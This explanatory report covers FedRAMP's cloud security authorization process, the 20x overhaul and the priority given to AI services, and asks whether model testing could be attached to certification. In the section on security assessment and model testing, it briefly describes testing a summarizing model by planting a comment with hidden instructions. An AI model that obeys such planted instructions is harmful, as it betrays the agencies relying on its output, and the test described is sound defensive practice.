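# FedRAMP as a precedent and vehicle for AI model testing requirements

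## What is FedRAMP, and why do federal cloud sales depend on it?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government program that checks the security of commercial cloud services before federal agencies use them. A cloud service is software or computing power that a company runs on its own machines and customers reach over the internet. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program. FedRAMP had about 660 certified services in July 2026, based on its test of whether the companies on its list answer their security email. It received replies for 652 services and none for another 10 (FedRAMP, 2026).

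Most commercial AI reaches federal agencies as a cloud service. When a federal employee asks a chatbot to summarize a memo, the memo goes to a company's data center, and the company then holds federal information. AI developers therefore generally need FedRAMP authorization to sell these services to the government, a very large customer. Some policy proposals would use this requirement to mandate tests of the AI models themselves.

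### The problem of repeated reviews

Federal law, mainly the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of that agency's information systems. According to FedRAMP, a White House circular also requires each agency to authorize its systems individually and explicitly accept the risk. An agency does this through an authorization to operate (ATO), a letter in which a senior official, called the authorizing official, accepts the risk of using a system.

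That arrangement suits a system that one agency owns and runs, but it works badly when thirty agencies want the same commercial product. Each agency would review the same data centers and login procedures, and the company would answer much the same questions thirty times.

The federal chief information officer, an official in the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), created FedRAMP in a memorandum of December 8, 2011. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, described the program's purpose in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024) as speeding up the safe adoption of cloud services and sparing agencies duplicate work. That document, usually cited as M-24-15, is still the governing policy. One thorough review against a common set of requirements is meant to produce a file that every other agency can use, though each agency still makes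 its own decision about the service.

The case for sharing reviews grew stronger as the market changed. In 2011 agencies mostly wanted rented computing infrastructure, and a large agency might need only a few suppliers. As Young pointed out, the same agency could now use hundreds of specialized software services, and it would be unworkable for every agency to review each one separately. Yet the shared list grew slowly. FedRAMP (2025) counted only just over 350 services that had completed the process in its first 13 years.

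### One product on the traditional path

The traditional route is called Rev5, after Revision 5 of Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a specific safeguard, such as a second login step for administrators. The steps below follow FedRAMP's guidance for providers, which it moved to its legacy pages in June 2026, when new rules came out.

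Imagine that a small company offers Precis, a service that uses a language model to summarize the public comments agencies receive on proposed regulations. The Department of Transportation wants to use it.

The department starts with its own information system, of which Precis will be one part. Following the federal standards described in FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, it separately rates the harm that losing confidentiality, integrity (the accuracy of the data) and availability would cause. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest becomes the impact level of the whole system. The department rates confidentiality moderate because some comments contain personal details, and availability low because a day without the summaries would do little harm. The system's impact level is therefore Moderate, which corresponds to a baseline of controls.

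The department also agrees to sponsor Precis, which means it will be the first agency to authorize the product under FedRAMP's standards. With the department's approval, FedRAMP can publicly list the product as "In Process."

The company then writes a system security plan, which sets out what belongs to the service, where data flows and how the company meets each control. FedRAMP advises assigning at least a technical writer, a technical expert and a project manager to the work. In FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?*, Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, spoke of "hundreds and hundreds of controls" that somebody has to be responsible for. Precis can reduce this work by running on a larger cloud that FedRAMP has already approved, because that cloud's existing assessment carries over.

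The company then hires an accredited assessor, a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes (officially a third-party assessment organization, or 3PAO). The assessor drafts a test plan, which the department should ideally approve, and then tests the service. The company must freeze development during the test so that the findings describe one version of the product. The assessor then reports the risks it found and recommends for or against approval. The company replies with a "plan of action and milestones," essentially a list of repairs with dates.

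Department officials read all of this and may ask for more testing. The authorizing official signs an ATO if they accept the remaining risk.

FedRAMP itself reviews the package only after these steps. It describes this review as "cursory." Its reviewers confirm that the package is complete and that the documents agree about the product's weaknesses. They may send questions back or ask for fixes. When they are satisfied, they list Precis on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalog of approved services.

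Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency now wants Precis too. It requests the security package, reads it, decides whether the risk is acceptable for its own purposes and signs its own ATO. The saving comes from not having to commission a new round of tests. FedRAMP recorded 350 new ATOs of this kind in fiscal year 2025, compared with 131 new Rev5 authorizations. That is fewer than one new reuse for each service on the list, so the benefit is probably concentrated in a limited number of popular products.

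Approval also brings continuing obligations. Every month the company gives its agency customers an updated repair list, raw vulnerability scans, incident reports and requests to make significant changes. An independent assessor tests the service again each year. Each agency must read these materials itself, and the sponsor has no duty to watch the product for the others. If the last agency customer leaves, FedRAMP lets the service stay on the Marketplace while the company looks for another, with a warning that neither FedRAMP nor any agency is monitoring it.

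This route is closing. In March 2025, FedRAMP announced an alternative called 20x, which relies on automated evidence and needs no sponsor for most services. Applications for new Rev5 certifications end on June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

### The 2022 Act and the presumption of adequacy

FedRAMP rested on executive policy alone for its first eleven years. Congress gave it a statutory basis on December 23, 2022, when the FedRAMP Authorization Act became law as part of the annual defense bill. The most important provision for reuse, in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, is that the security assessment in a completed FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate."

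In the example, the Environmental Protection Agency must start by assuming that Precis was tested adequately, and it needs a reason to demand more. Under the statute, agencies remain responsible for complying with FISMA, and an agency head may still determine that there is a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package.

Under Young's OMB memorandum, the presumption holds for agency systems at or below the impact level of the FedRAMP approval, and only while the provider keeps up its continuous monitoring. An agency can set the presumption aside if it finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient," but it must document its reasons and inform FedRAMP. The June 2026 rules are stricter about informal requests. FedRAMP (2026) bars agencies from requiring information beyond its own requirements unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and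 notifies the program.

The presumption applies only to the evidence about security. An agency can still decide that Precis is too risky for its intended use, or that it does not want the product. In Young's words, FedRAMP approval "is not an endorsement of a product or service." But the presumption makes it harder for a single agency to sustain extra security demands, while a requirement in FedRAMP's common rules applies to every provider that seeks certification. Anyone who wants to add a new kind of check therefore has good reason to seek it through the common rules.

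The Act also directed OMB to write new guidance. The resulting memorandum, M-24-15, rescinded the 2011 memorandum and reset the program's goals. Young wanted a marketplace of "many thousands" of services, and machine-readable evidence instead of paper. Companies were to sell agencies the same product they sell to everyone else, since special government versions tend to lag behind. M-24-15 also allowed FedRAMP's director to approve a service that had no sponsor if several agencies could reasonably be expected to use it.

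The statute's FedRAMP sections expire on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment. MeriTalk (2026), a trade publication on government technology, gives the deadline as the end of fiscal year 2027, almost three months earlier, but the date in the statute controls. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said in July 2026 that Congress was drafting a reauthorization and could use it to clarify the program's legal framework. Congress will therefore be reconsidering FedRAMP's legal text during 2027 for reasons unrelated to AI.

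### Who decides what

Four parties share control of FedRAMP. One of them, OMB, decides which kinds of cloud service the program covers, issues the policy that agencies must follow, and appoints the members of the FedRAMP Board.

GSA runs the program through an office under the FedRAMP director. The director decides which services receive FedRAMP's approval, and the office designs the process, reviews packages and maintains the Marketplace.

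The FedRAMP Board consists of up to seven senior officials, with seats for the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. Edwards (2024) reported that the other seats on the first Board went to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Air Force and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. By law, the Board establishes and updates the requirements for security assessments, consistent with NIST's standards. Under OMB's memorandum, the Board is not expected to take part in decisions on individual products, unlike the Joint Authorization Board, which it replaced in May 2024 and which had provided a separate route to approval. Representative Nancy Mace complained in September 2024, in remarks that FedRAMP later reprinted, that the administration had closed the old route before it had a substitute ready and had left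 companies in limbo.

The authorizing official at each agency makes the final decision, and FedRAMP approval cannot replace it. On paper, FedRAMP's director decides how much risk is acceptable for a service to carry the program's approval, and the agency official decides how much is acceptable for that agency.

On its *Federal Agencies* page, FedRAMP describes itself as a point of connection between agencies and companies, with no oversight or enforcement role toward agencies. OMB, the inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, check whether agencies follow the rules. FedRAMP has more power over companies because it can revoke a certification. The ten services that ignored the email test in July 2026 faced revocation.

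### From authorization to certification

On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP changed the name of its approval from "authorization" to "certification." Under the old name, Precis would have had a FedRAMP authorization and a separate authorization to operate (ATO) from each of two departments. People constantly confused the two, and some mistook FedRAMP's approval for permission to use the product. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the change was meant to avoid confusion with the agency's ATO. The Consolidated Rules, a single rulebook from June 2026, become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027.

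On the same day, FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High labels, which agencies also use for their own systems, with four classes of certification. FedRAMP describes the uses each class is suited to.

| Class | Nearest old level | Where agencies may presume the evidence adequate |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, setup and testing, or uses with extremely low risk |
| B | Low | Most Low-impact systems, and some higher ones with added safeguards |
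| C | Moderate | Most Low- and Moderate-impact systems, and some High ones with added safeguards |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level, excluding classified systems |

The classes match the old impact levels only loosely, because an impact level describes an agency's system and the harm a breach would do, while a class describes how much evidence a provider has agreed to supply and how often. FedRAMP states that a higher class does not mean a more secure product. A company with excellent security may choose Class A or B to keep its government price close to its commercial one. Agencies should not use a service at Class A, the entry level, for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class.

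Precis would therefore probably aim for Class C. The Department of Transportation would still rate its own system Moderate and would have to decide whether the evidence suited its use.

### A duty on agencies that works like a license

Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, told FedScoop that FedRAMP approval "really becomes a license to participate" in the federal market. This is a fair description of how business works in practice but slightly inaccurate as a statement of law, and the difference matters for any plan to attach new conditions to FedRAMP approval.

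Unlike a license, which binds the seller, FedRAMP places its legal duty on the buyer. Agencies must obtain or reuse a FedRAMP certification for every cloud service within the program's scope, so FedRAMP concludes that a company selling such a service to the government needs one. The Act does not make it an offense to offer an uncertified product, but an agency that uses one improperly will have to answer to its auditors. A company without a certification can still sell to banks, hospitals and foreign governments, and it can look for an agency willing to sponsor it, but it cannot easily find an agency that is allowed to use its service.

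The duty covers cloud services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf. OMB excluded search engines, social media that agencies use under their own policies, and systems that serve only one agency and are not offered as a shared service. Young allowed agencies to make FedRAMP approval a condition of a contract award only where enough vendors could meet it for effective competition, or where an exception to the competition rules applied.

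For AI, the most important feature is that the company holding the certification need not have built the model. According to FedScoop, no prominent generative AI startup appeared on the Marketplace in the spring of 2025, yet agencies were already using their models. OpenAI's were available through Microsoft's government cloud, and Anthropic had arrangements with Amazon Web Services and Palantir. Bitko advised model developers to find a partner that could supply the rest of the infrastructure. In such cases, a condition on certification would apply first to the cloud company, which would have to pass it on to the developer.

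### Security assessment and model testing

A FedRAMP assessment checks how well a service protects federal data. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of the program, told FedScoop that the process does not examine whether a system works as intended.

A security assessor reviewing Precis would ask whether the company encrypts the comments, whether a former employee can still log in, and how fast engineers repair a known flaw. Precis could do well on every count and still produce summaries that leave out most of the objections to a proposed rule. To find that out, a tester would have to give the model a large set of comments with known contents and compare its summaries with them. The tester might also plant a comment containing hidden instructions and see whether the model follows them. This is model testing, the evaluation of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Security assessment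 and model testing partly overlap, since the planted comment is arguably also a security problem, but they require different skills and produce different evidence.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, evaluates the most advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It examines the model itself, regardless of whose cloud the model runs on. NIST, in the same department, has formal duties in FedRAMP, chiefly writing the security standards the program relies on, but OMB's memorandum gives no comparable role to an office that tests AI models.

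## What did the 20x overhaul change?

Under Rev5, the company behind Precis had to find a sponsor, write a long security plan and freeze its product while an assessor tested it. FedRAMP reported that final authorizations in late 2024 were taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. 20x drops the sponsor requirement in most cases and replaces most of the written descriptions with data that software can check. It keeps the outside assessor and each agency's own ATO.

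### Indicators in place of control descriptions

A Key Security Indicator (KSI) is a short statement of a security outcome that a 20x provider must demonstrate. When FedRAMP first proposed the indicators, it called them an "abstraction layer" over the NIST controls. A 20x provider has more freedom in how to reach the outcome than a Rev5 provider, which accounts for each control separately.

The list in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has 46 indicators in ten groups, with five of them optional in at least some cases. A single indicator can stand for many controls:

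| Indicator | Wording | Related Rev5 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Securing Information | "Information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification." | 19, including cryptographic protection (SC-13) and protection of stored data (SC-28) |
| Logging Changes | "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." | 9, including event logging (AU-02) and control of changes (CM-03) |
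| Adopting Passwordless Methods | Passwordless login "when feasible," otherwise strong passwords plus a second login step that resists phishing | 17, including identification of users (IA-02) and management of their credentials (IA-05) |

Software can check much of this. A script could read Precis's storage settings every hour and report whether encryption is on. FedRAMP expected in its *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) that evidence could "often be derived automatically from technical configurations." Some indicators are harder to check automatically. Seven of the 46 concern "the effectiveness of" something, such as staff training or the company's spending on security. For another, the company has to demonstrate that its executives support its security goals.

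### What a 20x application contains

Suppose the company takes Precis through 20x at Class C. It lists the product on the Marketplace and then gathers evidence from verification and validation. In the firewall example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), verification means confirming that the blocking rules are in place, and validation means confirming that the firewall is actually blocking traffic. For encryption, the company could check Precis's storage settings and then try to open a stored file without the key.

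At Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for checking each indicator. The company must also supply at least six months of past results, which would let an agency see when a check failed and for how long. A product too new to have that history can still qualify if the company is already running the checks and agrees to build up the record.

The results go into a package with an overview, a record of the company's security decisions, and a real or sample copy of the regular report that agency customers will receive. Where FedRAMP has published a template, the company must supply the information in JSON, a text format that programs can read. An agency could then load the packages for fifty products into one dashboard and see which checks are failing. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed machine-readable packages for Rev5, the old path, but after public comment it limited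 the comprehensive version to Class D.

The evidence must also be recent. The company must have checked the package within the previous seven days, and an accredited assessor must have finished an independent assessment within the previous three months. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, an assessor can update it by reviewing only what has changed.

The company then applies to FedRAMP directly. Assessors used to submit applications for their clients, but FedRAMP ended this practice because it caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents. Under Rev5 the company needed a willing agency to finish the process, whereas under 20x it can get certified first and look for customers afterward.

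The automated checks continue after certification, a practice FedRAMP calls persistent validation. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, the program's director, Pete Waterman, and its chief of staff described this as a move away from "point-in-time assessments." At Classes B, C and D, however, an independent assessor must still cover every indicator at least once a year, and the automated checks provide results between those assessments.

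### The two pilots

FedRAMP first tried the method at the Low level. Phase 1 was open to any software service built for the cloud. FedRAMP asked each company for a machine-readable assessment that marked every indicator true, false or partial, with supporting evidence and an assessor's verification. It let participants choose the format so it could see a range of approaches.

A month later, after four complete submissions, FedRAMP (2025) summed up participants' message as "It works" and expected to make the Low path a formal route within two months. By August, FedRAMP (2025) wanted to test Moderate before opening Low to everyone, because most providers used Moderate. The Low path, by then renamed Class B, opened to general applications 14 months after the June forecast.

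According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, companies submitted 26 complete packages between May 30 and August 18, 2025. Reviewers finished only 13 before the phase ended in September, and a six-week government shutdown then interrupted the rest. FedRAMP's *Timeline* records 12 initial authorizations. Half the packages were still waiting for a decision, so 12 out of 26 is not a pass rate. If all 12 came from the 13 finished reviews, FedRAMP approved nearly every package it fully reviewed.

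FedRAMP found some packages excellent and others "terribly confusing." Waterman said, according to MeriTalk, that FedRAMP had lacked the staff for so many submissions and that too many of them "were not good enough." Products for managing governance, risk and compliance formed the largest category, so many of the participating companies already worked on security audits. Their results may be a poor guide to how an ordinary software company would cope.

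Phase 2 tested the Moderate level from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026, with much tighter entry rules. FedRAMP admitted companies that had passed Phase 1, AI services it had prioritized, and tools that help other companies produce or share compliance evidence. Applicants had to present their approach in advance. FedRAMP chose three products for the first group: Confluent Cloud for Government, the training system Meridian LMS, and the compliance tool Paramify Cloud. It planned to add up to seven more in January (FedRAMP, 2025).

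FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions and granted an initial eight authorizations, with more to follow. Reviews went faster when companies had defined in advance what would count as a failed check, and when assessors had read the code behind the checks. Assessors liked working closely with companies but were unsure how deep or broad their testing should be, and FedRAMP concluded that they needed more guidance.

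FedRAMP then shortened the list of indicators. In Phase 2 the list had included FedRAMP's own process requirements, which confused participants, so FedRAMP made them ordinary rules. It also considered different names for the two paths. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026), a Rev5 service would have been "FedRAMP Certified" after an assessment at one point in time, and a 20x service "FedRAMP Validated" because it kept checking itself. FedRAMP eventually called both "certified," so an agency has to look at the certification type to learn which kind of evidence it is getting.

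### The 2026 rulebook and its deadlines

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 (CR26) turned the pilots into a permanent path. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, CR26 took effect for new 20x certifications on July 4, 2026. FedRAMP opened applications for Class A on August 3 and for Classes B and C on August 31. The rules become mandatory for existing certificate holders on January 1, 2027, but a grace period lasts until the first independent assessment that starts after that date, so some services could follow older rules for part of 2027. New Rev5 applications end on June 11, 2027.

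CR26's new rules for finding, fixing and reporting security flaws have an earlier deadline. FedRAMP had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027. On June 10, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding directive on how quickly agencies must deal with known security flaws. Six days later, FedRAMP moved the date to December 7, 2026, and said it would revoke the certification of any service still not following the rules after March 7, 2027. FedRAMP can evidently impose a new requirement on every provider within six months when another agency's directive forces it to, although in this case it had already written and tested the rules.

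Class A has much lighter requirements than the rest of 20x. The company must have completed an outside security review in the past year, which can be a SOC 2 Type II report, a private-sector audit of how well its controls worked over a period of time. The company must address only seven of the 46 indicators, and automated checks are optional. No Phase 1 participant had wanted to reuse an audit of this kind, but FedRAMP built the entry class around such audits. After public comment, FedRAMP said it would give Class A providers two years to reach a higher class, instead of the one year first planned. Under the terms FedRAMP (2026) described in July, they have 12 months after gaining their first federal customer to begin the move.

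The latest marketplace counts come from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026), published on November 3. The table shows them beside the evidence CR26 calls for in each class.

| Class | Automated methods per indicator | Past results | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Optional | Optional | 7 | None |
| B | 1 recommended | Recommended | None | 12 |
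| C | 2 required | 6 months | 1 | About 14 |
| D | 4 required | 18 months | None | None |

20x has produced eight full certifications and about 26 from the pilots. Together they are about 5 percent of the roughly 660 services FedRAMP had certified by July. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. Pilot services must show progress toward the full rules at quarterly meetings with their customers or lose their certification. FedRAMP has labeled pilot services separately on the Marketplace since October 21 (FedRAMP, 2026).

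Perplexity, an AI search company, holds the only full Class C certification. The other seven full certifications are at Class A, where automation is optional. So by early November, only one product had met the complete 20x requirements for automated evidence.

### Class D and the services 20x cannot yet take

FedRAMP has not finished the rules for Class D, which is meant for systems where a security failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life. In its September 2026 draft, *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, FedRAMP said Class D would provide more assurance than the Rev5 equivalent and require considerably more investment from companies. It proposed a pilot for up to ten services, all of which would need a full Class C certification by December 1. Only Perplexity had that certification a month before the deadline.

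A more detailed draft, RFC-0036, followed in October and was less strict in places. RFC-0033 would have required a Class D service to run on a Class D cloud. According to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a summary by the security firm Lazarus Alliance, RFC-0036 would also accept a Class C cloud. RFC-0036 also changed a firm limit on using uncertified outside services to a recommendation. On November 16, FedRAMP postponed the pilot to January 2027 and extended this phase until at least June.

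The delay matters for companies that run their own data centers. So far, FedRAMP has designed 20x for services hosted on infrastructure it has already certified, and it planned to write rules for self-hosted services in the same phase. If those rules come late, a company new to the program could find Rev5 closed and 20x not yet open to it. This would affect an AI developer selling its model from its own data centers, but not one using Amazon's or Microsoft's government cloud.

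### Is 20x faster without being weaker?

The 20x path appears to be faster. FedRAMP granted the first Low pilot authorizations about two months after it began accepting packages, and the first full Class C certification about two months after applications opened. But these figures leave out the time companies spent preparing, and the pilots drew volunteers who had close contact with FedRAMP's staff. Rev5 reviews had also sped up. In December 2025, Waterman told the FedRAMP Board that his office was processing Rev5 packages faster than its 30-day target. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from dropping the sponsor requirement, a change that does not depend on automated evidence.

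Whether 20x is weaker depends partly on how well the old method worked. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that FedRAMP approved a major Microsoft product even though pages of written description had not given its reviewers enough information to vouch for the product's security.

Automated checks have advantages over such documents because they can cover every server, where an assessor might look at a sample, and can catch a setting that someone changed after the assessor left. FedRAMP has claimed that the indicators improved "confidence and overall security" in Phase 1, and that Phase 2 freed security teams from "checkbox compliance and performative security."

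An automated check is limited to confirming the condition someone wrote into it. Under the Phase 2 rules in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, each company set its own goals and pass/fail criteria for every indicator. The company behind Precis might log every change to its web servers but forget the tool its engineers use to edit the model's instructions. Its logging check would still pass every hour. An assessor who read the code and asked what it covered would probably notice the gap, but the results alone would not reveal it.

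The quality of the evidence depends on how closely the assessor examines it. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* describes the assessor's task as analyzing and validating the information the company presents. The assessors' uncertainty about how deeply to test is therefore a more serious problem than FedRAMP's positive recap suggests. Under the full rules, FedRAMP also requires an assessor at the higher classes, and 360 Advanced (2026) announced that it was the assessor for the first Class C certification.

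Another reason for caution is that mapping an indicator to a control is weaker evidence than testing that control. On October 13, 2026, FedRAMP added 18 controls to the list for its indicator on limiting users' access, without changing the indicator's wording. The additions may simply correct an incomplete list, but they mean a company could appear to cover 18 more controls without having done anything new.

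FedRAMP's recaps do not show whether 20x is a stronger method than Rev5, because neither compares the flaws that the two would find in the same product. The pilots showed that companies can produce automated evidence and that FedRAMP can review it. 20x is probably the stronger method for technical settings that change often, but for everything else it relies heavily on assessors' judgment, much as Rev5 did.

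### Where model test results could fit

FedRAMP could use some features of 20x for model tests with little change. It could add fields to its JSON templates for the model's version, the tester, the date and the outcome. The record of past results could show whether Precis became better or worse at reporting objections each time the company updated its model. And because companies now apply to FedRAMP directly, no single agency would have to demand the tests.

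In the Class D drafts, FedRAMP proposes that companies track foreign ownership, control or influence, which a scan of their servers would not reveal. Agencies would then decide whether it was acceptable. A rule on model testing could work similarly. The company would disclose its test results, and each agency would judge them for its own purposes.

Other features are practical only if checks are easy to run and repeat. Class C requires two automated methods for each indicator, and the company must recheck its package in the week before it applies. A simple test of Precis could meet those terms. The company could run 500 comments with known objections through the model every night and have a program count how many objections the summaries left out.

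Testing whether a model could help someone plan a cyberattack may take specialists weeks, and they may disagree about what the results mean. Software could confirm that a report exists, is unaltered and names the model version now in use, but not whether the testers tried hard enough. The rule that lets an assessor update an older assessment by reviewing only the changes would suit such slow work better than the weekly check. Letting companies set their own pass marks would be harder to defend for these tests than for encryption, where an assessor can judge a company's choice against published NIST standards.

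## How did AI services get priority, and what was asked in return?

FedRAMP gave AI services priority over other products in 2024 and again in 2025, with conditions both times. The first draft of the conditions included test scores for the AI model, but FedRAMP dropped the scores before it took any applications.

### The 2024 framework

President Joe Biden ordered the first priority scheme in Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave GSA 90 days to issue a framework for moving emerging technologies up FedRAMP's queue, starting with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images. The framework had to stay in force for at least two years (Federal Register, 2023).

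In a different part of the order, Biden told OMB to write recommendations for agencies on outside testing of AI, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and on independent checks of vendors' claims. He did not make the testing or the checks a condition of FedRAMP priority.

FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (January 2024) covered chat tools, coding tools and image generators, provided that generative AI was the product's main purpose. Precis, which only summarizes public comments, would probably not have qualified. Priority shortened the wait before a review began, but not the review itself. FedRAMP planned to stop prioritizing each type of product once it had authorized three of that type.

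An applicant also had to report its model's score on at least one benchmark, a standard set of test questions. FedRAMP intended to set pass marks high enough to put a model in the top quarter of the benchmark's public ranking. For chat tools, it named seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The applicant chose the benchmark, explained why it was relevant and disclosed any role it had in creating it. The applicant could vouch for its own application, because confirmation from an accredited assessor was optional.

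This was a mild testing condition, since a company that fell short would have gone back to the ordinary queue. The benchmarks measured how capable a model was, but a very capable model may still obey instructions hidden in a document. FedRAMP said it used the scores only to decide eligibility and left agencies to judge whether a product met their needs. It also mistakenly described HumanEval as a test of "scientific reasoning and knowledge-based question answering," which suggests its staff did not know these benchmarks well.

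FedRAMP received more than 200 comments on the draft and released the final framework on June 27, 2024. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), the framework replaced the benchmark scores with model cards, documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses and limitations. In a statement quoted in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools*, the program said that AI was developing so fast that FedRAMP would have had to keep changing the benchmarks, and that agencies wanted the products for very different purposes. Ryan Palmer, an adviser at the program, said people had generally liked the benchmarks but had asked how they related to agencies' actual uses.

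FedRAMP used the model cards only to confirm that a product was the type of AI its maker advertised. It said the purpose was "not to assess the performance of the AI capability." A company would therefore not have lost its priority for disclosing serious weaknesses in its card, as long as the card described the right kind of product.

The final version added one condition on conduct, that a company could use government data to train its general models only if the agency opted in. FedRAMP also added a fourth type of product, general-purpose connections (APIs) that let other software call a model. It made room for three services of each type, or 12 in all, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Finalizes Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, and could raise that number if agencies wanted more.

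The first applications were due by August 31, 2024, and FedRAMP promised to make its first decisions a month after that. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order after taking office in January 2025. FedRAMP removed the framework from its website on January 28, seven months after issuing it, and FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* confirmed that the framework no longer existed.

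### The 2025 criteria

The second attempt began with the Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, a group of agencies' technology chiefs that OMB chairs. According to GSA, the council wrote to the FedRAMP Board on August 12, 2025, urgently asking it to prioritize conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. The Board backed the request in an electronic vote, and FedRAMP published its criteria on August 18. GSA noted that the FedRAMP Authorization Act required the program to make the criteria public.

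FedRAMP (2025) required a company to meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What the company had to offer or show |
|---|---|
| Enterprise features | Single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts, permissions based on a person's role, and real-time analytics |
| Data protection | Separation of customers' data, and a guarantee that whatever a model learned from one customer's data would stay with that customer unless it agreed otherwise |
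| Demand | Demand from at least five of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or a specific recommendation from the CIO Council |
| Contract | Availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated government contracts |
| Readiness | The ability to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance |

None of the five requires a test of how the model behaves. The data guarantee comes closest, because it restricts what happens to a model after training, but a company could meet it even if its chatbot regularly made up facts. FedRAMP asked for benchmark scores in the first version of its criteria, a descriptive model card in the second, and no information about the model's abilities or limits in the third.

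Besides getting an early review, the companies contacted FedRAMP's director personally, got extra help before submitting their packages, and could submit them outside the pilot's normal window. After authorization, FedRAMP and its Board would help encourage agencies to adopt the product. The companies had to meet the same security requirements as others in the first 20x pilot.

GSA acknowledged that the focus on authorizing services quickly would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

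### What happened to the companies

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the priority list on September 2, 2025. FedRAMP reported that the service had the council's recommendation and demand from more than five large agencies. FedScoop reported that November that Perplexity was the second company to receive priority.

| Step | ChatGPT Enterprise | Perplexity Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
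| Priority | September 2, 2025 | By November 19, 2025 |
| Target | Low authorization by early November 2025 | Ready within two months of acceptance |
| First certification | January 9, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |
| Moderate or Class C | Announced April 27, 2026 (pilot) | October 28, 2026 (full rules) |

The January date comes from ChatGPT's page on the FedRAMP Marketplace. It probably marks the Low authorization, because OpenAI (2026) did not announce the Moderate authorization until late April. ChatGPT was then about two months late. The government shutdown, which ended on November 12, could explain up to six weeks of the delay.

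FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* page lists Perplexity's first certification, at the Low level. It came at least ten weeks after the company qualified for priority. Both companies may still have met the two-month condition, which applied to their own readiness and set no deadline for FedRAMP's decision. But GSA had advertised a process that took "a few weeks."

Four months was still much faster than Rev5 had been in late 2024, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from priority. The first ordinary volunteers in the Low pilot had needed only about two months. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may still have been preparing its package when it joined the list, but it gives no sign that priority got ChatGPT through faster than those volunteers.

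Perplexity later obtained a full Class C certification, whereas ChatGPT's still dates from the pilot. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reported three agency authorizations for Perplexity. FedRAMP's page for ChatGPT shows only one, even though more than five large agencies had wanted the product. That count may not reflect actual use. In a post quoted by Will, FedRAMP said that agencies were already using pilot-certified products widely but that it lacked the data to show this on the Marketplace.

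Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot certification at Class B, the level below ChatGPT's. Anthropic has started the 20x process for a product of its own, but FedRAMP lists the product as "not yet certified," with no agency authorizations.

Yet agencies can already use Anthropic's Claude models with more sensitive data than Class B or C is designed for. Anthropic's help pages direct customers to Claude for Government and to Amazon's and Google's clouds, all of which the company describes as FedRAMP High environments. Anthropic warns that Claude Enterprise, its standard business product, is not FedRAMP authorized when bought through Amazon's marketplace. Agencies can also get Anthropic's models through Perplexity's service, which GSA (2025) described as offering models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Perplexity's own.

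So the list of priority services is a poor guide to which models agencies use. If FedRAMP had required model tests in return for priority, Perplexity would have needed results for models that other companies built. Anthropic could have skipped the tests for its own product and still reached agencies through Amazon and Google.

### Priority as a reward with conditions

The way FedRAMP set these conditions is the most useful precedent for requiring model testing. It needed no new law, and the 2025 scheme went from request to publication in less than a week. FedRAMP also set conditions that do nothing for the security of federal data. It asked for AI services to be on GSA's contract schedule and to have demand from five agencies because this served the government's wider aim of getting AI to its employees quickly.

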